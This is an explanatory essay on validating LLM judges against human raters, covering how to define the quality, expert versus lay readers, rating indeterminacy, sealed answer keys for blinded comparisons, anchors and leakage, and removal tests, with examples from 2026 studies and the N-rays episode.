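Agreement between methods is most persuasive when they are unlikely to share the same errors, which is why Campbell and Fiske required validity to be tested by unlike methods. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic metric to rank 15 models by the correctness of their written answers to legal questions. It then ranked them again using an LLM judge that followed a rubric, and a third time using legal experts who scored the answers blind. Both of these rankings correlated with the first at more than 0.88. A shared bias toward polished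 prose is unlikely to explain this agreement, especially since the models' answers tended to sound relevant even when they were wrong.

Even this agreement is only about the order of the models, not how good they are. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions predicted the same order, with a correlation of 0.94. But the best model answered 90.5% of those questions correctly, while no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness on written answers.

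## Defining the quality and choosing the people who judge it

Human verdicts can provide an outside reference, which agreement between judges does not, but only if the raters answer the right question and have the ability to answer it. Before collecting ratings, a team therefore has to write down what the quality is, who can recognise it, and what would show that they have.

For the first step, Chehbouni and colleagues use a distinction from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. A background concept is everything people might mean by a phrase such as "good writing". A systematised concept is the one meaning the researchers adopt, such as "prose that the editor of a literary magazine would print with only light changes". The meaning they adopt largely determines who should rate the writing. Editors should rate it under that definition, but people who buy novels should rate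 it if the definition is "prose that keeps people who buy novels reading".

A job title or degree is only indirect evidence that someone can recognise the quality. When the quality is a summary's faithfulness to its source, a team can plant a contradiction and see whether the raters catch it. The team can't run this kind of check for fiction, so it has to rely on weaker signs, such as whether raters make the same choice on a second reading and give reasons that point to the text.

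Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, turn such decisions into a form with 45 questions, including what the criteria miss, whose values they embed and who the evaluation is for. They want teams to define the quality before choosing a judge, so that the judge's abilities don't shape the definition. They also suggest describing what an output must not do, because faults are often easier to put into words than merits.

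### What "better overall" leaves open

Suppose one story has clean, vivid sentences and a predictable plot, and another has a strange, memorable plot and some clumsy sentences. Someone asked which is "better overall" must decide how much plot matters compared with sentences. Two readers can agree about every strength and weakness of both stories and still choose differently. An LLM judge's verdict also depends on how it weighs such qualities, and you can't tell from the verdict what that weighting was.

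A total score also hides how the criteria are weighted. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) examines a Korean writing rubric under which LLM essays earned higher totals than students' essays. Their advantage came from a narrow set of formal criteria, so it did not mean the LLM essays were stronger in every respect.

In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a platform for comparing literature reviews, a Qwen judge agreed moderately with experts on whether a draft covered the expected papers, with a rank correlation of 0.552. On "overall utility", it reversed their ranking. The experts put the human drafts first, but the judge's verdicts gave those drafts an Elo score (a rating based on wins and losses) of 310, against 2,490 for GPT-5.2's drafts. The vagueness of "overall utility" doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the judge also did poorly on more specific criteria, such as whether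 the evidence supported a draft's claims.

Naming a criterion is also not enough to define it. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares an LLM judge with human raters on 11 named aspects of human-written stories. The rank correlation exceeded 0.30 only for "elaboration", and it was 0.01 for "surprise".

Raters can disagree about a criterion even when it has a written definition. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score the SummEval news summaries on four criteria. They compared the scores with the median rating of three experts, using Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance, but on fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. Crowd workers who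 had rated the same summaries also disagreed with the experts on fluency, with an alpha of −0.39.

Alpha counts a difference in level as disagreement, so a negative value can mean that one side gave consistently lower scores without reversing the ranking. Haldar and colleagues point to a possible cause in their instructions, which asked for no formatting problems although every summary in the set is in lower case. The experts may have ignored the missing capitals. The models' internal activity seems to capture much of what the experts meant by fluency, because simple classifiers trained on it to predict the expert ratings reached alphas of 0.56 and 0.60. A mismatch over the definition or the scale is therefore a more likely explanation than an inability to detect fluent prose, though the classifiers may also have learned to recognise which system wrote a summary.

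### Expert and general readers

The choice of raters can reverse a result even when everyone answers the same question about the same texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers produced 150 excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced another 150 from the same instructions and sample passages, a method called in-context prompting.

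The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers from the recruitment platform Prolific then compared the excerpts in pairs, one human and one AI. The writers never judged their own work. Neither group knew who or what had written each excerpt. In one task they chose the excerpt they thought was better written overall. In the other they also saw a passage by the original author and chose the excerpt that better captured the author's style.

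| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of readers | 28 | 516 |
| Readers per pair | 3 | 19 |
| Writing quality: odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) |
| Writing quality: implied share of choices for AI | 27% | 57% |
| Writing quality: agreement within the group (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Style: odds ratio | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Style: agreement within the group (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.10 |

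An odds ratio below 1 favours the human writers and one above 1 favours AI. These ratios make the preferences look larger than they were, because they divide the odds that an AI excerpt wins by the odds that a human excerpt wins. In a choice between two excerpts, those odds are reciprocals, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds that AI wins. An odds ratio of 0.13 corresponds to ordinary odds of 0.36, or AI winning about 27% of the time, which means the human excerpts won nearly three times as often as the AI ones, rather than eight times. The two groups still differed widely, and they favoured opposite sides.

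The kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's to more than two raters. A value of 0.08 means that two general readers picked the same excerpt about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two MFA-trained readers did so at least 70% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected less agreement among general readers because tastes vary. They also tried to rule out careless answers by requiring a two- or three-sentence explanation for each choice and excluding people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison.

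An automated judge can therefore match the choices of one group of readers but not those of another. A program that always picked the AI excerpt, without reading either one, would match 57% of the general readers' choices on writing quality but only 27% of the MFA-trained readers'. With the general readers, it would also pass the usual test of agreeing with people as often as they agree with one another, because two general readers agreed on only about 55% of pairs.

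The preferences also depended on which system wrote the text. For 30 of the authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works. Both groups then preferred the AI excerpts on writing quality, the MFA-trained readers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. A judge that favoured human prose would have matched the experts well in the first condition and poorly in the second, even though neither the judge nor the readers had changed. Raters should therefore see outputs from the kind of system that the judge will score.

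The expert group is limited because its members had all written human texts used in the comparison, and their similar training may have given them shared tastes. The three models are now old, so the result is better evidence about readers than about how well AI writes.

Whether expert writers or lay readers are the right judges depends on what the evaluator is for. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a related study with the same 28 writers, adds 131 lay judges because expert writers don't always represent the people who buy books. A literary magazine might reasonably validate its automated evaluator against expert writers, and a publisher of popular fiction against lay readers.

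### Reader profiles and conflicting findings on AI fiction

Differences between readers may also explain why studies disagree about whether AI fiction is good. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five public datasets with 1,471 stories and ratings from 101 people. They described each story by 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, variety of topics and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories that person had rated higher, and recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

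Sorting the readers by these contributions produced two groups. Surface-focused readers, mostly non-experts, responded mainly to readability and rich language. Holistic readers, mostly experts, gave more weight to thematic development, rhetorical variety and shifts in feeling. Marco and colleagues didn't use expertise to form the groups, and students of literature fell into both.

Readers' preference for AI stories ranged from 58% in one dataset to 2% in another.

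| Dataset | Readers | Human writers | AI systems | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLM | 68 business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 58% |
| Confederacy | 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23% |
| PronvsPrompt | 6 critics | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13% |
| TTCW | 7 critics and writers | Authors published in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | 2% |

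The readers became more expert from the first row to the last, but the human competition also became much stronger, so the change in readers alone can't explain the fall from 58% to 2%. The two profiles have a similar problem, since readers in different datasets rated different stories, and 68 of the 101 readers came from a single dataset. Chakrabarty and colleagues provide stronger evidence that readers matter, because both of their groups read the same pairs. Marco and colleagues add a plausible account of what the groups respond to, which a team can use when writing its definition. For example, if the intended quality includes thematic development, lay readers choosing the "better" story may not be measuring it.

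### Items with more than one reasonable rating

Sometimes a rater sees good reasons for two different ratings of the same item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when the item lacks context or the criterion is vague. Most validations force each rater to choose one rating, then treat the majority's choice as correct. Guerdan and colleagues recommend instead asking each rater for a response set, which is every rating the rater considers reasonable.

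Suppose a chatbot calls a politician "a clown", and ten raters must decide whether the reply is toxic. Two think only "toxic" is a reasonable answer, three think only "not toxic" is, and five could accept either. If those five have to choose, they give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt and answer "not toxic". Two automated judges rate the same reply ten times each.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Either | Forced choice (toxic : not toxic) | Accept "toxic" | Accept "not toxic" |
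|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 : 8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Judge A | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 : 8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Judge B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 : 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Judge A matches the people perfectly under forced choice, while Judge B gets the majority label wrong. But Judge B has the same response sets as the people and differs only in answering "toxic" when either rating would do. The squared error between the judge's acceptance rates and the people's is (0.7 − 0.2)² + (0.8 − 0.8)² = 0.25 for Judge A and 0 for Judge B.

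Suppose a company wants to hide any reply that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. It would hide this reply if it used the people's response sets or Judge B's, but not if it used Judge A's. The forced choices don't reveal Judge A's error, because the people and Judge A both split 2 to 8, though for different reasons. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices alone unless the instructions specify what to do when several ratings are reasonable.

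Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choice but was 30% less consistent with human filtering decisions than Mistral Small, which ranked seventh. The datasets contained no human response sets, so the researchers constructed them from the forced choices, under a range of assumptions about how often people who gave one answer would also have accepted the other. Plausible assumptions can therefore produce an error of 30%, but nobody has measured it in real raters. When people rarely accept a second answer, comparing the full distribution of forced choices worked almost as well as using response sets.

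The simplest remedy is to leave nothing for raters to resolve, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling them to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In simulations, one rating per item with these instructions was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings with vague instructions. Where the instructions can't cover every case, a team can collect response sets. A team that already has forced choices can collect both forced choices and response sets for a small sample, and 100 items were enough in the experiments. A team with only forced choices should at least compare the proportion of raters choosing each answer with the judge's proportions, instead of keeping only the majority label.

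Response sets take little extra effort on a yes-or-no question, and may even be quicker for a rater who can't decide between the two answers. They are slower on a scale with many options, because the rater has to consider each option separately.

### When the human ratings are the problem

Chehbouni and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the human ratings used to validate judges may not be valid either. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of generated text, which found that researchers often left their criteria undefined and gave raters vague instructions. In interviews, practitioners were also unsure what expertise their raters needed. Researchers studying the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk found that data quality declined over time despite attention checks. If human ratings don't measure the intended quality, a judge's correlation with them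 is little evidence that the judge measures it.

The objection is right about many existing datasets, but it doesn't justify trusting a judge without human ratings, since the judge usually receives the same vague criterion. It is better to fix the problems the objection identifies, starting with the instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend in *LLJ Cards* that teams run a small pilot on random and difficult cases, and revise the criteria where they are ambiguous. Raters can train on the pilot items, which the team then leaves out of the validation.

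Measuring agreement between raters shows whether the quality was defined clearly and the raters were chosen well. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 model responses with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs, and no pair fell below 0.939. When an automated evaluator disagrees with raters who agree this closely, noise in the human ratings is unlikely to be the reason.

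But human raters, like automated judges, can agree because they share an error. SummEval's crowd workers, unlike its experts, rated the four criteria almost interchangeably, which looks like another halo effect. Training can also make raters agree on a convention that nobody outside the project holds. Training suits qualities defined by a rule, such as compliance with a company's policy. It suits taste much less well, because readers who have been trained to agree no longer represent general readers.

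Where disagreement remains after training, the team should keep each person's ratings instead of averaging them, both for the reasons Guerdan and colleagues give and so that it can later analyse the results by how much the raters agreed. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners graded essays from the Thai bar exam. On three contested answers, one gave low marks and the other two gave high marks. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 agreed with the two and only one gave marks close to the third examiner's. Labelling these answers by majority would count those 22 judges as correct and discard a qualified examiner's judgment.

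The last fix is to limit the claim to the people sampled. Validating a judge against the MFA-trained readers would show that it agrees with American creative-writing graduates about short literary excerpts from particular systems, not that it measures literary quality. The same caution applies to harmful content, where *LLJ Cards* cites strong disagreement between annotators who were familiar with gang-related activity and those who were not.

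### Choices to record

The number of raters per item matters most when opinion is close to evenly split. If 60% of a public prefers one excerpt, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will pick it 65% of the time, and a majority of nineteen about 81%. Three raters may be enough for a checkable fact, but they are too few to show reliably what a divided public prefers. The record should also state how the team recruited the raters, what training they had, and how many the team excluded and why.

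Pairwise comparison doesn't require raters to use a scale in the same way. But the better output in a pair may still be bad, so a team deciding whether an output is good enough to release needs absolute ratings. The human raters and the automated judge should use the same format, which they did not in the SummEval studies.

"Equally good" and "cannot tell" should be separate answers, because "equally good" is a judgment about the items and "cannot tell" is a sign that the rater lacks the information or competence to judge them. If many raters choose "cannot tell", the team may have picked the wrong people or left out necessary context. When raters are forced to choose an item, those who would have given either answer pick almost at random. Chakrabarty and colleagues forced a choice, so their data can't be used to separate how much of the low agreement among general readers came from differing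 tastes and how much from pairs that seemed about equal.

For a judge of short fiction aimed at a general audience, the record might look like this:

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended quality | Prose that makes people who buy novels want to read on |
| Main raters | 19 recent novel buyers per pair, with no training beyond two practice pairs |
| Second group | 3 fiction editors per pair, with results reported separately |
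| Format | Pairwise, for both people and judge |
| Permitted answers | First, second, equally good, cannot tell (with a reason) |
| Ratings kept | Every individual answer, with the rater's group |
| Scope of the claim | Novel buyers in the country sampled, excerpts under 500 words, the systems tested |

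## Running blinded comparisons with a sealed answer key

A model's reputation can sway even well-chosen raters. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by misleading some participants about which chatbot they were about to use. They assigned each of 162 participants one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each participant read a page that named a model and gave its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of them, the page described the model they would use. Another third read about a stronger model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might expect GPT-5, and the rest read about a weaker one.

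| Average rating before use | Told it was a stronger model | Told the truth | Told it was a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Intelligence (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

The outer columns differ by 0.43 standard deviations on usefulness and 0.66 on intelligence. One sentence in the paper places this first survey before the description, in which case the gap would be due to chance, but the rest of the paper treats the ratings as a response to the description. A gap that large in the intelligence ratings would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0009).

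Participants then worked with their model on an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms. Their ratings moved towards the model's real performance, but the gap between people who had expected a stronger model and people who had expected a weaker one did not fully close. The first group still gave higher ratings, although their models were weaker on average. The quality of the finished work depended on the model, and the description had no detectable effect on it. Whether the model had met a participant's expectations predicted how much their opinion changed, but the quality of the work did not.

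That last contrast is less striking than it looks. Saying that a model exceeded expectations is close to saying that one's opinion of it rose. The quality scores came from GPT-5, whose rank correlation with human raters was only 0.30 (about the same as the raters' correlation with one another), and noisy scores predict little. The description's effect on the ratings doesn't depend on GPT-5's scores. Because of that effect, Morabito and colleagues want evaluations that rely on users' judgments to hide the model's identity or at least measure what users expected.

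### The procedure

A blinded comparison of two writing systems, rated by both people and an automated judge, could run as follows.

1. Write a script that draws the items from the full pool using a fixed seed, a number that makes a random draw repeatable. This stops anyone from swapping in items that favour one side, and an outsider can rerun the draw.
2. Remove names, sign-offs and formatting habits that identify the source. If layout is part of the intended quality, it has to stay, even though it may give the source away.
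3. Pair outputs that have the same content and similar length. Otherwise raters may simply choose the more interesting subject.
4. Put each system on the left in half of the pairs, and show the pairs to each rater in a different random order.
5. Repeat some pairs later with the sides swapped. A rater who always picks the left-hand text will contradict their own verdict on every repeat.
6. Give people and the judge the same cleaned texts, instructions and permitted answers.
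7. Hand the answer key to someone who neither rates nor analyses, and publish its hash (explained below).
8. Lock every verdict from the people and the judge, settle which raters to exclude, and only then open the key.

A team should decide which raters to exclude before it opens the answer key, because once it knows the results it can find reasons to doubt raters whose judgments it doesn't like. Morabito and colleagues checked submissions for bots and careless work without knowing which description each participant had read, and replaced ten people before analysing any outcome.

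### Sealing the key

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string, and there is no practical way to recover the file from the string. A team that publishes the hash of its answer key before rating starts therefore commits to that key without revealing it. Once the team releases the key, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

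Hashing alone doesn't hide a short key. If a key records only which system is on the left in 20 pairs, it has 2²⁰ possible values, about a million, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds to find the one that matches. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this. The seed that assigns the sides also has to be secret and hard to guess, since anyone with the script and the seed can regenerate the key. The seed that selects the items can be public.

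In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used a script with a fixed seed to build a pack of 70 items for a physician to assess. They did not store the correct answers beside the physician's responses. After the session, they reran the selection and recovered the keys for all 64 items that had one (the other six were ratings and open questions). This helps auditing because outsiders with the same inputs can repeat it. However, it does not seal the key from the team, who could have run the script at any time, and the seeds for this pack and a later one, 20260809 and 20260817, look like dates. Rebuilding the key also depends on the inputs staying unchanged, which a hash published in advance would let others confirm.

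### Hidden references and anchors

Engineers who test audio compression have long had to check whether their listeners can hear the differences being tested. In the International Telecommunication Union's standard for such tests, ITU-R BS.1534, listeners compare several processed versions of a recording with the original and score each from 0 to 100. The unlabelled versions include an untouched copy of the original, called the hidden reference, and two deliberately poor versions, called anchors. The anchors sound muffled because a filter has removed everything above 3.5 kHz from one and above 7 kHz from the other.

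A competent and attentive listener should give the hidden reference a score near 100. The standard recommends excluding listeners who score it below 90 on more than 15% of the items. Without the anchors, listeners who hear only good versions may spread their scores across the whole range, so an average of 60 could mean different things in different tests.

The method is easy to apply to tasks with a known right answer. In a test of summaries, the hidden reference could be a summary that experts have checked line by line, and the anchor could be the same summary with several contradictions added. The automated judge should also score both. If it gives the anchor a high mark, the team learns before comparing any real systems that the judge may not reliably penalize contradictions.

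Fiction is harder because no text is correct by definition. A published passage could serve as the hidden reference, but readers may recognize it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* did not compare AI excerpts with the famous authors' own passages because judges could find the originals online and would tend to choose any they had already read. Excluding raters who dislike a supposedly excellent passage would also build the team's taste into the result. An anchor that any reader would reject, such as a story with its paragraphs shuffled, is a safer attention check.

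### Three designs in practice

Al-Edreesi, Al-Gaphari and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Person Identity Change Under Source-Coupled Multi-Human Generation*, used blinded raters to check a face-recognition program. They were studying an image generator that redraws scenes containing two people, using reference portraits of either both people or only one, the target. The program scored both faces as closer to their portraits when the generator received both portraits, and the researchers wanted to know whether people would agree.

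The researchers followed a written protocol to select 80 of the 111 scenes in which the program could measure both versions. Each scene gave two comparisons, one for each person in it. Five raters each judged all 160 comparisons, giving 800 responses. Each version appeared on each side equally often, and the raters had no access to the mode, the scene's identifier or the program's scores. The researchers changed the panel's membership for administrative reasons, without access to the results, and locked it before decoding which image came from which mode.

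| Whose identity | Two-portrait mode better | One-portrait mode better | No clear difference | Unable to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other person | 370 | 0 | 4 | 26 |
| The target | 184 | 34 | 151 | 31 |

The top row is an easy test, since the one-portrait mode had no picture of the other person. The bottom row is more informative, but its result depends heavily on letting raters report no clear difference. Half of the usable responses favoured the two-portrait mode and 41% favoured neither. If raters had been forced to choose and had split the undecided cases evenly, the two-portrait mode would have won about 70% of the time. Dropping the undecided cases would have raised that to 84%.

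The raters' verdicts support the program's findings on the direction and relative size of the two effects. The raters never saw the images in which the program failed to find or track a face, so their verdicts can't be used to check how it handled those. Al-Edreesi and colleagues also designed the human check after they knew their main results, so they knew which answer would suit them when they wrote the protocol, even though the raters were still blind.

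Chakrabarty and Dhillon's writing study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, is a good model for pairing by content. Its writers and the language models worked from the same prompt, which set a target length and described an existing passage in detail, including what happens, in what order, and whether the narrator speaks in the first person. The two excerpts in a pair therefore told the same events at about the same length, and a reader could not choose one because it had the better plot. This also means the comparison does not test the ability to invent a plot.

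Three experts and five lay judges compared each pair, and the majority decided. Majority decisions make a preference look stronger than individual votes do, so the experts' 82.7% preference for human excerpts over those from models without fine-tuning is not comparable with a percentage of individual votes.

Fox and colleagues study LLM judges that look for facts missing from AI-written medical notes. Almost all of their evidence comes from models checking other models, so the physician's session matters. It lasted 58 minutes and included items from several stages of the work.

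| What the physician assessed | Items | Machine's verdict shown? | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a quotation supports an extracted fact | 10 | Yes | 10 supported | 72–100% |
| Whether a flagged defect was real and the repair worked | 8 | Yes | 8 confirmed | 68–100% |
| Whether a panel of models was right to reject a test item | 6 | Yes | 6 confirmed | 61–100% |
| Whether a discarded finding was a real omission after all | 10 | No | 0 real, 2 abstentions | 0–28% |
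| How serious a missing fact would be | 20 | No | 14 matched the models' grade | 48–86% |
| Which of two disagreeing judges was right | 10 | No | 10 for the same judge | 72–100% |

Fox and colleagues call the answers in the upper three rows endorsements, because the physician could see the machine's verdict and did not object to it. They call the answers in the lower three rows measurements. The perfect agreement in the upper rows doesn't show that seeing the verdicts influenced the physician, since those tasks were different and perhaps easier. The distinction is still worth copying, because the statement that a doctor validated the data could describe either.

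The samples are also too small to establish high accuracy. If only 75% of the extracted facts had good quotations, a random sample of ten would still be perfect about 6% of the time.

The bottom row compares two ways of building a judge. One lists the facts in the consultation and checks the note for each, while the other scores the whole note at once. The physician did not know which judge had given which verdict, or whether anyone had altered the note, and agreed with the fact-by-fact judge on all ten notes. On two of them, the other judge may have been reacting to a defect that the item didn't mention, so eight out of eight is the fairer count. Raters who see less than the judge saw are answering a different question. Both abstentions in the session came from items that showed only part of the note, and on one of them the physician commented that more of it was needed.

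### What blinded comparisons have found

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* compared 100 stories by people with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 volunteers gave 441 sets of ratings on 11 aspects of creativity, or about 2.2 sets per story. An LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the same aspects. Neither the volunteers nor the judge was told who had written each story.

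| Average score (1–5) | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

People rated the two sets nearly equally, with statistically significant differences only in authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of AI. The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 aspects and gave every one of them full marks on six.

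The paper describes this as a strong bias towards AI text. That description fits the novelty scores, where the judge's gap was 0.70 and the people's was 0.15. It fits overall creativity less well, because the judge's gap was 0.10 and the people's was 0.11, so the judge's main fault there was that it gave nearly everything a 5. Including a deliberately bad story would have shown whether the judge could give a low mark.

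Two features of the design weaken the comparison. The human and AI stories answered different prompts, so they were not paired by content. Readers could also choose between English and Italian, and 91% of them were native Italian speakers. Anyone who read a human story in Italian read a translation by Gemini 3 Pro, which may have made the human and AI stories seem more alike than they were.

*LitReview Arena* had stronger blinding and much better-matched raters. Its 105 researchers compared anonymised literature reviews on topics from their own fields, with the sides randomised, and could answer "tie" or "both bad". On overall utility, AI systems won 208 of the 904 decided comparisons with human drafts, or 23%. Elo ratings based on the experts' choices were 1,669 for the human drafts and 1,449 for GPT-5.2's, which implies that the human draft would win about 78% of the time. The Qwen judge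 reversed this ranking with a gap of 2,180 points, which implies that it would almost never choose a human draft over one by GPT-5.2.

The agreement figures are consistent with the automated judges sharing errors. On overall utility, the Qwen judge and a DeepSeek judge agreed with each other on 75% of verdicts, and two experts agreed with each other on 86%, but the Qwen judge agreed with the experts on only 61%. Part of this shortfall comes from the scoring method, because the judge had to pick a side even when the experts had called a tie, and it received half credit for those pairs whichever side it picked.

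*LitReview Arena* attributes the reversal to a preference for AI writing, but its own rankings don't fully fit that explanation. The judge ranked human drafts above those of two AI systems, GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the experts also ranked at the bottom. A simple preference for AI authorship would have put the human drafts last. The judge may instead favour something that the top AI drafts have and the human drafts lack, such as a certain kind of polish. Blinded comparisons can reveal such a reversal, but finding its cause requires controlled changes to the texts.

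### How blinding fails

Removing a name doesn't help if raters can recognise the style. Suppose raters spot the AI text in 30% of pairs, always vote against it when they do, and split evenly on the rest. The human text then wins 30% + 35% = 65% of the time, even if the two are equally good.

A team can test whether the blinding held by asking people to guess which text came from AI. The question reveals what the study is about, so it should come after all the verdicts or go to a separate group. Accuracy near 50% is good evidence that the blinding held. Higher accuracy is harder to interpret when the guesses come from the same raters, since someone who thinks AI writes badly will guess that the text they liked less was the AI one. With a separate group, the team can look at the pairs that the guessers couldn't tell apart. If the raters' preference is just as strong on those pairs, recognition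 is unlikely to explain it.

Indirect evidence from the writing study suggests that the blinding held for at least some of the excerpts. When the researchers later told expert writers that they had preferred AI excerpts, many were shocked and doubted that they could still tell good AI writing from human writing. In *LitReview Arena*, the experts' own knowledge could weaken the blinding. The topics came from published surveys with more than 50 citations, so an expert in the field might recognise a draft that resembled the original survey.

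Hiding the source of each item doesn't remove raters' stake in the outcome if they know the hypothesis. The physician in the clinical-notes study was one of its authors, had designed the materials and knew what the paper claimed. Fox and colleagues disclose this and add a second session that shows how much the machine's reasoning can change an answer.

In that session the physician graded 24 facts as critical, supporting or peripheral without seeing the machine's grades. Ten were facts that the machine had graded critical and found missing from the note, and the physician agreed that one of those ten was critical. Later that day the physician reviewed the 15 facts on which the two had disagreed, this time seeing the machine's grade and reasoning, and then agreed that six of the ten were critical.

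Some of these changes were probably improvements. A cough that seemed minor on its own became critical alongside leg symptoms that suggested a blood clot in the lung. But the second review covered only the disagreements, so it could raise agreement with the machine but not lower it. A fairer review would also have reopened some of the agreed items, and would have pointed out the clinical context without revealing the machine's grade. Fox and colleagues report both counts, with the blind one first. They also had a clinician with no part in the study grade 12 findings from a companion study, blind and under the same rules. Nine grades matched the reference exactly and three were one step away.

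Automated judges also need blinding, and their prompts can reveal the answer. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked nine vision-language models to describe short silent animations of two triangles. Psychologists use these animations to test whether people attribute intentions to moving shapes, and in some, one triangle seems to coax or mock the other. Three LLM judges scored the descriptions, and the researchers compared the scores with published averages for groups of people.

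An earlier version of the judges' prompt included the human average for the animation being scored. An audit found that this made the comparison partly circular, and the researchers removed the averages before the final scoring. In the final results, the models averaged 2.3 out of 5 for attributing intention, compared with 4.3 for typical adults. A judge that saw an average of 4.3 in its prompt and moved each score a quarter of the way towards it would have cut that gap from 2.0 to 1.5, regardless of what the models had written.

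The final prompt still includes what each animation was meant to show, as the original protocol for human raters did. Judges need that information to decide whether a description is appropriate, but not to decide how much intention it attributes to the triangles. A judge told that the triangles drift at random could give a low intention score because of that label rather than the description. Scoring intention in a separate call without the label would prevent this. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well the judges agree with people on these descriptions, so the size of any effect the label still has on scores is unknown.

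When part of the answer key leaks into the judge's prompt, the leak is easy to spot by reading the prompt but can't be seen in the scores. Before the team locks the judge's verdicts, someone outside the team should read the exact text the judge received, including file names and any examples, and look for anything that also appears in the key.

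## Removing information to see what a verdict rests on

A judge's prompt shows only what information the judge could have used. To find out what it did use, a team can remove some of that information and run the judge again. For example, a verdict on whether a summary is faithful to its source should depend on the source. If the judge gives the same verdicts without the source, they rest on something else, such as the summary's style or what the model already knew about the subject.

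A famous use of this test comes from physics. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new form of radiation that he called N-rays. He detected them by a slight brightening of a spark or a phosphorescent strip. According to *September 1904*, a short history from the American Physical Society, many other scientists, most of them French, soon reported seeing the rays, and hundreds of papers followed. When physicists elsewhere saw nothing, believers replied that those physicists' eyes were not sensitive enough.

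In 1904 the American physicist Robert W. Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and watched a demonstration in which an aluminium prism supposedly spread N-rays into a spectrum. In the dark, Wood secretly removed the prism, and the observer went on finding the bright points in the same places. Hines's *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* reprints Wood's letter to *Nature*, which describes a second removal. Steel supposedly gave off N-rays, and an observer said he could see the hands of a dim clock better when Wood held a steel file near his eyes. Wood swapped the file for a piece of wood of the same size and shape, which supposedly gave off none, and the observer still reported the improvement. The observers had agreed about an effect that didn't depend on its supposed cause, and within months almost nobody believed in N-rays.

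### A benchmark built from authors' claims

Papers in computer vision usually show a new method's output beside those of older methods and say which is best on some criterion, such as preserving thin structures. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) turns these comparisons into a test for vision-language models that act as judges. Each question shows two to four outputs for the same input, cropped from one row of a published figure and labelled with letters. It names one criterion, and the judge answers with a letter. The judge doesn't see the caption, the methods' names or the authors' claim.

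The answer key is the output that the authors claimed was best. The 309 questions come from 109 papers, and random choice would score 32.2%. Of the 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 68.6% and Grok-4.20 scored lowest at 39.8%.

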